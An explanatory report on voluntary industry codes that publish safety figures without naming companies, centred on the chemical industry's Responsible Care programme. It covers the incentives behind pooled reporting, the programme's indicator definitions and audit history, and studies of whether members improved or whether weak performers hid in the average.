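# Voluntary industry codes that report safety figures without naming companies

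## How unnamed reporting works and what incentives it creates

Non-attributed reporting means publishing results without saying which firm produced which figure. Firms send their safety numbers in confidence to a trade association or another trusted body, and the public sees a total, an average or a trend for the whole sector. Versions of the practice exist in chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to join similar arrangements. Participation is voluntary in that no law requires it, although an association may make it a condition of membership.

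Because these codes publish safety figures without naming companies, supporters expect firms to report more honestly, while critics expect weak performers to hide in the average.

### The four steps

Members first agree on safety indicators, such as chemical releases per year, that every firm defines in the same way and collects regularly. Each firm sends its figures to a data custodian, which combines them into a total, average or rate for all reporting firms. The custodian or the association then publishes only this aggregate figure.

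If the definition of a "release" leaves room for judgement, a firm can shrink its count without lying. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries or spills, while leading indicators track precautions or early warnings, such as overdue inspections. Large spills tend to have witnesses, and the law often requires a separate report of them, so a firm that omits one from its return runs some risk of discovery. Hardly anyone outside the plant knows how many inspections are overdue. Leading indicators are therefore likely to be the figures that firms most want to keep private and that a custodian finds hardest to check. But lagging indicators can miss decaying precautions, because serious accidents are rare enough that a sector can go years without one.

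### What "confidential" can mean

A scheme can hide a firm's figures from the public, from the firm's peers or from the regulator, and these are separate decisions. Hiding them from the public protects the firm against bad press and nervous customers, but still lets other members see who is lagging and press them to improve. Hiding them from peers protects commercial information but removes that pressure. Hiding them from the regulator protects the firm most strongly against penalties, but leaves the one body with legal power to act knowing no more than the public.

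Calling safety data "confidential" does not specify who can see them, and schemes differ on this. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code and the best-known example, only a hired consultant at first knew how each member was doing. Chemical distributors, which store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, had a different arrangement. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), their association required an outside auditor to inspect every member, and the inspected company owned the report and usually kept it from the public. For distributors of particularly hazardous chemicals, however, a group of 18 manufacturers paid for an additional inspection and could read the result before signing or renewing a contract.

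### Why firms with a shared reputation form codes

Codes of this kind are unusual. Nash counted thousands of national trade associations in the United States and only about seven with a code of environmental management. Part of the explanation is how outsiders judge companies. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) argued that the public, activists and investors know little about the performance of individual firms and so tend to judge an industry as a whole. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies also fell, and those companies could not have prevented this by running their own plants better.

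Lenox and his co-workers call an industry's shared reputation a reputation commons. Every firm benefits from it, any firm can damage it, and no firm can exclude the others. A careful company gains little by publishing its own figures alone, because readers can do little with them without comparable data from competitors, and activists may single the company out because it disclosed them. So the leading firms try to raise everyone's performance together, or at least to show that it is rising.

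Nash's comparison of industries fits this account. Codes appeared mostly in commodity sectors such as chemicals, oil and forest products, which sell to other manufacturers. The public hears about their accidents but rarely notices their products. Patients experience the benefits of medicines directly, so drug makers had no plans for a code, even though a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to side effects. Sectors with codes also tend to have a few very large firms, which account for much of the industry's reputation and can afford the fixed costs of running a scheme. The textile industry is an exception that makes the motive clearer, because its code served to set members apart from importers. Joining was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part.

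Another motive is to avoid government regulation, which Nash hypothesised is the main function of these codes. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) accept that some programmes amount to greenwash, but they hold that the founders' motives matter less than whether firms change their behaviour, since a programme that starts as a defence against regulation can become more serious. That seems right for judging results, but the motive still shapes the design. An association that wants to defend a shared reputation needs a figure for the whole industry, which aggregate reporting provides. Named figures would lead people to judge each company separately, which would benefit the best performers but worry the other members.

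### The case for confidentiality

The most direct argument for leaving out company names is legal, because a firm that records its own failures creates evidence that can be used against it. Potoski and Prakash observed in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that firms may be reluctant to commission audits unless the findings are covered by attorney-client privilege, which shields communications with lawyers, because regulators may punish violations that a firm discloses itself. They were writing about environmental audits, but the same reasoning applies to any safety figure that a prosecutor, a plaintiff or a journalist could use.

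Compulsory publication can also reduce what a firm knows about itself. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of economic research on how sellers reveal quality, describes models in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to gather less information. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them. Similarly, a plant that must publish its near misses under its own name has a reason to stop looking for them, which would deprive its engineers of early warnings without benefiting the public.

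Dranove and Jin mention two further reasons why even good performers may withhold their figures. A firm with excellent numbers this year may fear being obliged to publish next year, when its numbers could be worse by chance alone. Disclosing one dimension of quality can also draw effort away from the others. Pooling eases the fear of a bad year because outsiders can't see any single firm's results. It does less to prevent misdirected effort, because members trying to lower the published total may still neglect whatever it leaves out.

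These arguments show that named reporting can suppress information, but unnamed reports may also be incomplete. A firm that is less afraid to report may still see no reason to prepare its return carefully.

### The case against it

Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. An industry's better reputation for safety helps every firm in it, including those that never join the code and those that join but do nothing. Potoski and Prakash report that some associations respond by making the code compulsory for members. But membership is itself voluntary, so a firm that finds the demands too heavy can leave.

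Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts weak performers more than strong ones. Lenox points out that membership works partly as insurance. A company that is sued can cite the fact that it follows the industry's standard practices as evidence that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its actual record is below the norm. This protection is most useful to the firms with the most to fear from a lawsuit. If the scheme neither screens its members nor shows their individual results, weak performers also have good reason to join because membership makes them look as good as the rest.

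Moral hazard concerns how members behave after they join. A member bears the full cost of its own safety spending, but the whole industry shares the reputational gain. When nobody can see an individual member's performance, it loses little by reducing its effort. Lenox adds that this can be self-reinforcing, because if courts and the public judge a member's diligence by what other members do, the standard falls as those members cut back.

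Not every firm will behave this way. Very large companies may invest anyway because they would lose more than others if the scheme collapsed, and Lenox cites a model in which some firms keep a code going as long as membership costs them less than the regulation they would otherwise face. A scheme can therefore survive when some members invest and others don't, but the aggregate figure does not show how many don't.

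### Why silence usually counts as bad news

Under ordinary conditions, firms might disclose their results without any scheme. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how competition could force them to, an argument known as unraveling. Suppose ten firms each had a different number of incidents last year, from one to ten. Customers know this range but not which firm had which number, so they assume that every silent firm had the average of 5.5. The firm with one incident gains by publishing a verified figure. That raises the average among the other nine to 6, so the firm with two incidents gains by publishing too. The average then rises to 6.5, and the firm with three follows. This continues until only the firm with ten incidents is silent, and customers can infer its figure.

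The argument depends on strong assumptions, which Dranove and Jin list. Disclosure must cost nothing, quality must have a single clear dimension, firms must know their own quality, and buyers must know the range of quality on offer and correctly infer what silence means. If disclosure is costly, only firms above some threshold of quality will disclose. An entire industry may also prefer silence if disclosure would reduce demand for every firm. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes may be less harmful than others.

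Buyers are also often too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player had private information and decided whether to share it with another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They benefited from withholding it because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their mistakes. People living near a chemical plant are in a different situation from players in a laboratory game, but there is no obvious reason why they would be more sceptical.

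Pooling further weakens the pressure to disclose, because it gives every firm an innocent reason not to publish its own figure. If all ten firms send their numbers to a custodian and the custodian publishes a total of 55, a customer can no longer infer anything from a particular firm's silence, since the firm is following the industry's procedure. The firm with one incident could still publish its figure, unless the code forbids it, and if customers then became suspicious of the others, the unraveling could start again. But the firm would have to pay for its own verification, customers would have no comparable figures, and it would embarrass the companies whose reputation it shares. Most firms in that position can be expected not to publish their own figures.

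### Audits, public disclosure and sanctions

A code that doesn't name companies must discipline its members in other ways. Potoski and Prakash identify three tools, which they call swords: external audits, public disclosure of information, and sanctions against members who break the rules. Unnamed reporting provides little of the second tool, public disclosure, because the public learns about the sector but not about individual firms. These codes therefore rely more on audits and sanctions.

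Nash's scale of monitoring runs from self-monitoring and self-reporting, through voluntary peer review and mandatory third-party verification, to public review. Her scale of sanctions starts with a manager's own conscience and peer pressure and rises through disclosure to peers, expulsion and public disclosure to compulsory fines. A trade association cannot easily impose the stronger sanctions. Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation among competitors, bars members from collectively boycotting a rival, and Lenox expects that fines would worry antitrust authorities too. That leaves penalties that members accept voluntarily and can escape by resigning. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes overcome this weakness by relying on the coercive power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

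A scheme can punish members without naming them publicly, as the chemical distributors' association did. Nash records that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a check of their written policies, and nine more after 1998 for refusing an on-site inspection. The association acknowledged the expulsions but declined to name the companies. It expelled all twelve for refusing verification rather than for poor safety results. The inspections established that a company had management procedures but did not measure how well they worked.

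Potoski and Prakash warn that an association may also build a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them, because reputations change slowly. The risk is larger where the public sees only a total. An association that narrows the definition of an incident will report fewer incidents, and outsiders cannot recalculate the total under the old definition without each firm's returns. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in rule changes, and they cite the forestry industry's programme, which has a review board of 18 independent experts.

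According to *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes worldwide, weak monitoring and enforcement rules leave members free to shirk even when the standards are strong. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that facilities can adopt and have certified, is a counter-example. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 facilities and found that those in the programme reduced their emissions more than others, despite what they call a weak mechanism for monitoring and sanctions. In a later review they describe the improvement as modest. "Weak" is also relative here, because certification normally involves an outside auditor and cost a facility between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up. The result supports the view that light checks can be enough for some purposes,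 but it is little evidence that a scheme with no checks would work.

### When a firm reports honestly

These considerations fit into one inequality. It is a simplification, and it treats the firm as a calculating whole, but it shows which parts of a design do the work. A firm reports truthfully if

p × L < V + q × F

where p is the chance that someone traces a bad figure to the firm, L is the loss that would follow in lawsuits, penalties and lost business, V is the value of the feedback that the firm gets for an honest report, q is the chance that someone catches the firm concealing, and F is the penalty for concealment.

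Confidentiality lowers p, the probability that a reported figure is linked to the firm. Under named publication, p is 1 and the firm faces the whole of L, the loss from being identified. Under pooling, p falls close to zero, though leaks, court orders and informed guesses keep it above zero. Confidentiality does not raise the expected penalty for false reporting, q × F, where q is the probability of being caught and F is the penalty. If nobody checks the returns, q is zero, so the expected penalty is zero however severe the rules are, and honest reporting depends entirely on V, the benefit the firm gets from it.

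A hypothetical firm would lose $10 million if its figures became known, and it values the feedback at $200,000. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the firm gains by reporting honestly. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $500,000 and the firm does better to conceal, unless the expected penalty for concealment exceeds $300,000. If an audit catches one concealment in ten, the actual penalty would have to exceed $3 million. An association can hardly fine a member that much, though expulsion might cost the firm as much if customers or insurers insist on membership.

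Feedback rewards honest reporting only when what the custodian returns depends on what the firm submits, such as an analysis of the firm's own incidents or advice on how other members solved the same problem. A published average doesn't meet this condition, because a firm that submits a false figure can still compare its true figure with the average as well as an honest firm can. In a scheme that publishes a total and returns nothing else, the value of feedback, V, is therefore close to zero. Firms may still report truthfully out of habit, professional pride or indifference, but the design gives them little reason to correct an under-count. Under-reporting, which means leaving out or downgrading events that the rules cover, is also usually less work than a full return.

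The inequality also has no term for how safe the firm is. A member can satisfy it, honestly report a terrible year, and suffer no consequence. The same low p that led the member to report honestly also creates the moral hazard described above.

### Twenty firms and one total

An accurate total can still conceal a lot. Suppose a sector has twenty firms of equal size, each with 100 incidents a year, so the published total is 2,000.

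| What happens the next year | Published total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One firm halves its incidents, the other 19 stay the same | 1,950 | −2.5% |
| 19 firms improve by 10%, one doubles its incidents | 1,910 | −4.5% |
| 19 firms improve by 10%, one rises from 100 to 290 | 2,000 | 0% |

Every firm in the example reports truthfully, but the sector figure still hides what individual firms did. In the first case, one firm improves greatly, and the public sees a change that could pass for chance. In the second, one firm becomes twice as dangerous, yet the headline figure is better than in the first. In the third, the other firms improve by a tenth, and a single firm can nearly triple its incidents before the sector total stops showing an improvement.

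Departures also distort the figure. Suppose that after the second case the firm with 200 incidents resigns and nothing else changes. The average per member falls from 95.5 to 90, or almost 6%, although no plant has become safer. A custodian can guard against this by reporting how many firms took part and recalculating earlier years for the same group. It could also publish the highest and lowest individual values beside the total. This would disclose the 200 without naming the firm, although in a sector of only a few firms most readers could guess which one it was.

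## Responsible Care: what chemical companies report and what is published

In the chemical industry, national trade associations hold the data. Many of them have collected safety and environmental figures since the early 1990s under a common code, Responsible Care. The European and global associations still publish only pooled results. The American association now publishes several of the same figures for each company, so the two approaches can be compared within one code.

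### From Canada to nearly 70 economies

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted Responsible Care in 1985. According to von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, the Bhopal disaster hastened the association's decision to make the code compulsory for members, who had to review their safety practices and publish what they found. Polls in the period showed favourable opinion of the industry falling from 30% to 14%. A Dow Canada survey found that people within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by the industry as a whole, much as Lenox's idea of a reputation commons would predict.

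The American Chemistry Council (ACC), then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1988. It still requires members to take part (*Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, 2026). The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which oversees the code worldwide, described national programmes in 40 countries in its *Responsible Care Status Report* (1996). Canada and Australia also required members to take part, but some countries were less strict. In Austria only about a tenth of members took part, though they accounted for 40% of the country's chemical production. Brazil's association planned to make the code compulsory once 90% of its members had adopted it.

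By 2024 Responsible Care had reached nearly 70 economies. ICCA (2021) lists eight features that every national programme must have, including performance indicators and procedures to verify what members do. None of the eight requires an association to publish each company's results.

### Injuries per hours worked

The current reporting rules come from ICCA (2025). A lost-time injury is one that keeps a worker off the job for at least a day, and the rate is the number of such injuries per million hours worked. American companies also report a recordable rate, which covers a wider group of injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid. *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, gives a formula that scales the recordable rate to 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

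At a hypothetical company, 1,500 employees each work 2,000 hours, for a total of 3 million hours. Nine of them suffer recordable injuries, and four of those nine miss at least a day of work.

Recordable rate = 9 × 200,000 / 3,000,000 = 0.6 per 100 full-time employees

Lost-time rate = 4 × 1,000,000 / 3,000,000 = 1.33 per million hours

The lost-time rate looks more than twice as high, although it counts fewer injuries, because its base is five times larger. Some countries count an injury only after three days' absence. Under that rule, the lost-time rate would halve to 0.67 if two of the four injured employees came back sooner. ICCA converts such figures using an approximate conversion table.

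Contractors' hours are harder to establish, and ICCA lets companies estimate them from the number of contractors, a typical working day and the days they spend on site. Suppose 400 contractors work on site for 250 days and suffer four lost-time injuries. If the company assumes an eight-hour day, it reports 800,000 hours and a rate of 5.0 injuries per million hours. If it assumes a ten-hour day, it reports a million hours and a rate of 4.0, which is a fifth lower for the same four injuries.

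### Emissions per unit of output, and transport incidents

ICCA asks for emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds (chemicals that evaporate easily) and greenhouse gases in tonnes per year. It asks separately for production in millions of tonnes. Dividing emissions by production gives emissions per unit of output, which can change differently from total emissions. *The 2025 results of the Responsible Care program demonstrate exceptionally strong progress*, from the Finnish industry association Kemianteollisuus, reports that participating companies cut greenhouse gas emissions by nearly 10% in 2025 while the industry's output rose by 10%. If the participants' own output grew at that rate, their emissions per unit fell by about 18%. ICCA's greenhouse gas indicator counts carbon dioxide from energy use but not from the chemical processes themselves, so it understates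 the emissions of companies whose reactions release a lot of it.

For transport incidents, ICCA uses national definitions where they exist. An American company counts an incident if it must file a DOT 5800 report with the Department of Transportation. In countries with no definition of their own, a spill during shipment counts if it exceeds 50 kilograms or litres of dangerous goods, or 1,000 of other goods. Serious injuries, damage above €50,000 and incidents that involve the emergency services also count in those countries. A worldwide total therefore combines incidents counted under different definitions.

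Distribution incidents at member companies fell by about 35% between 2017 and 2023, according to the American Chemistry Council, while the tonnage shipped rose by 10%. Incidents per tonne shipped therefore fell by about 41%. Members reported 410 DOT 5800 incidents for 2023, and 85% of them had one of the mildest severity ratings.

### Process safety events under API RP 754

Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, such as the leak at Bhopal. In 2012, after several prominent accidents, ICCA's board ordered a common worldwide measure of process safety, and the working group aligned it with the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754).

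The standard starts from a loss of primary containment, which is an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from a process, even steam or nitrogen. A release with the gravest consequences is a Tier 1 event, and one with lesser consequences is a Tier 2 event. Under ICCA's own criteria a release at a company's site counts if it meets at least one of these tests:

- it causes a recordable injury or sends someone to hospital;
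- it causes at least $2,500 in direct damage;
- it leads to an evacuation or an order to shelter indoors;
- it exceeds a threshold quantity for the substance.

The rate is the number of events × 200,000, divided by the total hours worked by employees and contractors. Working hours are an odd denominator for leaks. If two plants with identical equipment each have two events a year, but one employs 400 people and the other, more automated, employs 200, their rates are 0.5 and 1.0. The rate also counts every event equally. With a damage threshold of $2,500, minor events can easily make up most of the count, and ICCA encourages associations to add a severity score.

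Companies may choose between two sets of threshold quantities, based on different international systems for classifying chemicals. ICCA's working group expected the choice to have little effect on the overall count but more on individual companies' counts, and it warned companies against comparing their results with those of firms that use the other set. This is a reasonable technical argument for pooling the figures, because the choice of thresholds can distort a ranking of companies even if it hardly changes the total. API RP 754 covers both leading and lagging indicators, but ICCA collects only Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts, which are lagging.

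### Where the company's name disappears

If a worker at a European plant breaks a wrist and misses a week, the plant records a lost-time injury. The company adds it to the injuries at its other plants and reports a company-wide figure to the national association. That figure does not show each plant's injuries separately, so people who live near the plant could not find its results even in a table that named the company.

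The national association knows which company sent which figure. Cefic, the European Chemical Industry Council, described the older version of the reporting chain alongside its pooled results. In that version, each association added up its members' figures and sent a national total to ICCA, and Cefic combined the national totals into a European one. The associations did not pass on company names or individual figures.

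Since ICCA introduced a new web platform in 2024, national associations have sent it each company's figures separately, still without the company's name. The Turkish association, TKSD, told its members in *Update on ICCA Responsible Care® KPI Reporting* (2024) that "Blinded Company Data" would go into the new system. The Malaysian association, CICM, tells its members that ICCA requires detailed information at company level.

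ICCA may still be able to identify a company whose name has been removed, because the platform also collects each company's industrial activities, number of facilities, workforce and total production. If a country has only one large maker of synthetic rubber, anyone who knows the industry could probably identify its entry. But company-level entries would also let ICCA publish the spread between the best and worst performers, which it could not calculate from national totals.

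### Self-ratings in the early American scheme

The first American figures described effort rather than results. Von Knebel writes that members rated their own progress each year on a six-point scale: no action, evaluating existing practices, developing plans, implementing plans, management practices in place, and reassessing those practices. The association encouraged them to go at their own pace. A company could give itself a 5 for having a procedure to prevent leaks, even if its leaks had not decreased.

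Only the hired consultant saw individual ratings, and the public saw totals for the industry. An average of 4 could mean that every member was implementing its plans, or that 60% of members had reached 6 and the other 40% had done nothing.

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) dates its collection of safety metrics to 1993, so it was soon gathering figures for actual harm as well as companies' self-ratings. In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review called Management Systems Verification, and about 60% of members took part. The review did little for the code's credibility outside the industry because it used no independent auditors and the association did not routinely release the results. A 1996 editorial criticized "inadequate accountability". By the early 2000s the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply, which could mean that every company complied or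 that the rules were not enforced.

### Certification from 2003, and figures with names

Legal requirements also came to cover more of the code, from about 13% of its content in the early years to about 75% by 2000, according to an estimate that von Knebel cites. Membership was therefore no longer evidence that a company did much more than the law required. Public distrust persisted, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised new fears about the security of chemical plants.

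In 2003 the ACC made third-party certification compulsory. Members had two years to obtain it and to complete a first cycle of facility audits, and the association could remove those that failed to do so. The audits began in 2004. A company with 26 to 40 sites had to have at least six of them inspected, and a company with more than 40 at least eight. A company with 40 sites could satisfy the rule by having 15% of them inspected. Members also chose their own auditors, which made the reform less credible to outsiders.

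The American Chemistry Council's newest leaflet, *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026), reports more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004, or a little over 90 a year. The 2025 edition, *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers*, reported that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo audits. If both counts refer to the same system, the average facility undergoes an audit about once every 13 years.

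The same reforms introduced public reporting of performance metrics, also for credibility. Von Knebel does not say when the American Chemistry Council (ACC) first published the metrics with company names. The ACC says only that its members have tracked and reported such metrics for more than 20 years. This fits a start in the early 2000s, but the ACC does not specify whether the metrics were reported as industry totals or company results.

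Today the American Chemistry Council publishes the following for individual members and for partner companies, such as carriers, over the past three years:

| Subject | What appears under the company's name |
|---|---|
| Process safety | Tier 1 events, with severity scores from 0 to 135 |
| Transport | DOT 5800 incidents, ranked by severity |
| Workers | Hours worked, recordable injury rate, rate of injuries with days away from work, employee deaths |
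| Air | Sulphur oxides and nitrogen oxides |
| Water | Net water consumption |

A customer or a journalist can compare two members and see whether either is improving. The list omits energy efficiency and greenhouse gas emissions intensity, which members also report to the association.

The ACC states on the page that it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the data, and it provides them "as is", without any warranty that they are accurate or complete. This is consistent with the audit programme, because the auditors confirm that a company meets the code's requirements, and a company with a certified management system can still submit a wrong number. But publishing names gives a company more to lose from a poor safety figure, so by the incentive argument above it makes checks more necessary.

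Outsiders can check some of these figures, because DOT 5800 reports go to a federal department and OSHA has published injury rates for individual workplaces. But OSHA did not believe that the highest rates in its own files were accurate, and it warned readers against calling those workplaces the most dangerous in the country. For Tier 1 events, readers of the ACC's tables depend largely on how each company classified its own leaks.

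### What the pooled American figures leave out

The ACC also publishes totals for its whole membership, usually as a percentage change since 2017. Comparing the last two leaflets gives a different impression from reading either alone. The last column below shows the change between editions that the two percentages imply.

| Measure | Change since 2017, 2025 edition | Change since 2017, 2026 edition | Implied change between editions |
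|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 process safety events | −22% | −24% | −3% |
| Recordable injury rate, employees | −24% | −26% | −3% |
| Recordable injury rate, contractors | −6% | −11% | −5% |
| Distribution incidents | −35% | −26% | +14% |

The 2025 edition puts distribution incidents 35% below their 2017 level, and the 2026 edition puts them 26% below. The newer figure is correct, but the leaflet does not mention the increase since the previous edition. Part of the change may come from corrections or from companies joining and leaving, since the American Chemistry Council (ACC) reserves the right to revise its data. The contractor injury rate also rose after the ACC's *Responsible Care Safety and Sustainability By The Numbers* (2024) reported an 11% reduction, but it had returned to that level by the 2026 edition.

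In July 2026 the ACC announced a record-low employee injury rate for the third year in a row and described its members as five times safer than American manufacturing overall. The recordable injury rate is too narrow to support that claim, because it measures harm to workers and is weak evidence of the chance of a large release. The 2026 leaflet classes 88% of Tier 1 events as low severity, a score of 3 or less out of 135. It doesn't give the number of events or describe the remaining 12%, which readers have to look up in the company tables. Studies conflict on whether the programme itself made members safer.

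### Europe and the global association still publish totals

Cefic's pooled European results cover 20 countries and run to 2016. They show that sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two-thirds over ten years and nitrogen oxides by about 45%, while lost-time injuries worsened slightly in the final year. Coverage varies by indicator, and only 15 associations supplied data for greenhouse gases. Some associations had stopped surveying their members about emissions, and the report's emissions figures for their countries came instead from the European Pollutant Release and Transfer Register, which public authorities publish.

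Cefic has since built a tool for companies to rate their own implementation of the code. Cefic's *European Responsible Care Self-Assessment Webtool* (2022) describes the tool as voluntary, with results aggregated at national and European level. The tool places each company at one of four maturity levels, so it resembles the American self-ratings of the 1990s more than the company tables that replaced them.

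At the global level, the difficulty has been collecting enough figures to pool. ICCA acknowledged in 2021 that the number of associations with complete data changed from year to year and that many had limited means to get accurate figures from volunteers. Its performance reporting section contains no worldwide totals. ICCA announced in *More than 30 National Responsible Care Associations Commit to Enhancing Safety* (2024) that more than 30 associations, roughly half, had pledged to report through the new platform. Two years later the European database was still incomplete, and TKSD's *Responsible Care KPI Webtool 2026 Cycle Now Underway* also asked Turkish companies to enter figures for earlier years. ICCA's *KPI Reporting* page directs only members to the reporting site.

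Regional reports can contain more complete data and still leave out company names. The Gulf association's results for 2022 drew on 999 entries from 39 companies across 26 metrics, according to Indian Chemical News' *GPCA releases its responsible care 2022 performance metrics report* (2023). That would be almost a complete set if every company had to report every metric. The headline figure was a 17% fall in recordable incidents for the companies as a group.

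Companies can still publish their own results, and large ones do. BASF's *Process safety* page gives a worldwide target of no more than 0.10 high-severity incidents per 200,000 working hours by 2030. BASF counts only severe incidents, so its rate is not comparable with one based on all Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. When ICCA needed more data in 2021, it gathered five years of figures from the public reports of the 25 largest chemical manufacturers. The companies whose results remain hidden in pooled figures are therefore probably the smaller ones. Also in 2021, ICCA estimated that on average 70% of the chemical companies in any country, mainly small and medium-sized firms, might not be fully implementing the code.

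## Responsible Care: did members improve, and did weak performers hide?

Four studies of American chemical companies examine how Responsible Care affected its members and their industry. They use federal pollution and accident records and share prices, rather than the figures that members sent to the American Chemistry Council (ACC), and compare members with chemical companies outside the association. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. One study attributes a large fall in serious accidents to the code, but its estimate is fragile.

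### Dirtier firms were more likely to join

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. Plants with at least ten employees must report to it if they handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical.

A plain total in pounds would have been misleading, because the register covers phosgene, once a war gas, as well as food colouring. King and Lenox therefore divided the pounds of each chemical by the smallest accidental spill that a company has to report. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its kind:

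Relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that sector and year

A positive score means a plant is dirtier than expected for its size and products. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

In 1990, the first full year of the code, about 130 of the firms (8.6%) were members. Firms with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members. As a rough estimate from the published coefficients, a firm with the average 8.6% chance of membership would have about a 12% chance if its relative emissions were one standard deviation higher. If it worked in sectors that were dirtier by one standard deviation, its chance would be about 20%, and greater size had a similar effect. So there was adverse selection, but a firm's size and line of business predicted membership better than its relative emissions did.

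Dirtier firms had the most to learn from better-run competitors and the most to gain from looking like them, so they could have joined for either reason. King and Lenox call the second a smoke screen, and they found no sign that it grew worse over time. Firms that joined after 1990 were also dirtier than non-members, but so were those that left, and clean companies did not leave to escape the association's reputation.

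### Members did not cut pollution faster

King and Lenox found that members' relative emissions improved more slowly each year than those of non-members, after allowing for size, sector and starting level. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of the yearly changes, but unlikely to be due to chance. If dirty firms had joined mainly to learn, their emissions should have fallen faster than those of similar non-members.

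King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. They suggest that the code may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to non-members.

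These comparisons assume that members and non-members of the same size and sector are otherwise alike and report their emissions with equal care. King and Lenox concede that members may report more accurately, which would make them look dirtier than they are. To remove any such constant difference, they also compared each firm with itself over time. The gap between members and others was then no longer statistically significant, but this test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It provides weak evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members and none that they improved faster.

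Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticise how King and Lenox estimated employee numbers. King and Lenox had figures for 1996 only and estimated earlier ones from the production changes that plants reported to the register. Many plants seem to have misunderstood the question about production changes, and one whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

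Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had yearly employee numbers and a different way to account for which firms join. They looked for instruments, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If many such plants then pollute less than similar plants owned by non-members, the code is a likely cause.

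The working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A simple comparison showed much higher pollution per employee at members' plants. The instruments removed most of that gap, which suggests that firms with harder pollution problems were more likely to join. The remaining increase was small and could have been due to chance, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That is equal to about four years of the average decline of 4% a year.

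The gap between the two versions shows how much the size of the effect depends on the sample and the model. Some of the instruments are also open to doubt, including whether the firm was a member the year before, which in the working paper raised a typical plant's chance of membership from 1.7% to 91%. If a firm joined because of a lasting pollution problem that the data do not capture, last year's membership reflects the same problem. The instruments passed the usual statistical tests, but those tests can miss bad instruments. Still, neither version found that members cut pollution more than others did.

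In the working paper, the code's effect on pollution per employee was worse at plants that had been cleaner to begin with. Dirtier plants did somewhat better, perhaps because other members put pressure on them or shared useful methods. If that is right, some of the slackening came from firms that had been performing well and found that membership was enough to protect their reputation, rather than from dirty firms hiding.

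### Serious accidents: a large effect from a fragile model

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they combined the pollution register with OSHA's accident records for 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. They estimated that the code prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69%.

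Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants. The reduction appears only when members' accidents are compared with the model's estimate of how many they would have had without the code.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All serious accidents | Process-safety and code-related accidents only |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, recorded | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members' plants, recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
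| Members' plants, modelled with the code | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members' plants, modelled without the code | 4.31 | 6.70 |

The model estimates its equations for joining and for accidents together, which allows it to detect hidden factors that affect both. Companies with an unexplained tendency to join also had an unexplained tendency to have accidents, which is further evidence of adverse selection. Under the model, this means that members' plants were far more dangerous than they looked, and that the code must have held their accidents down.

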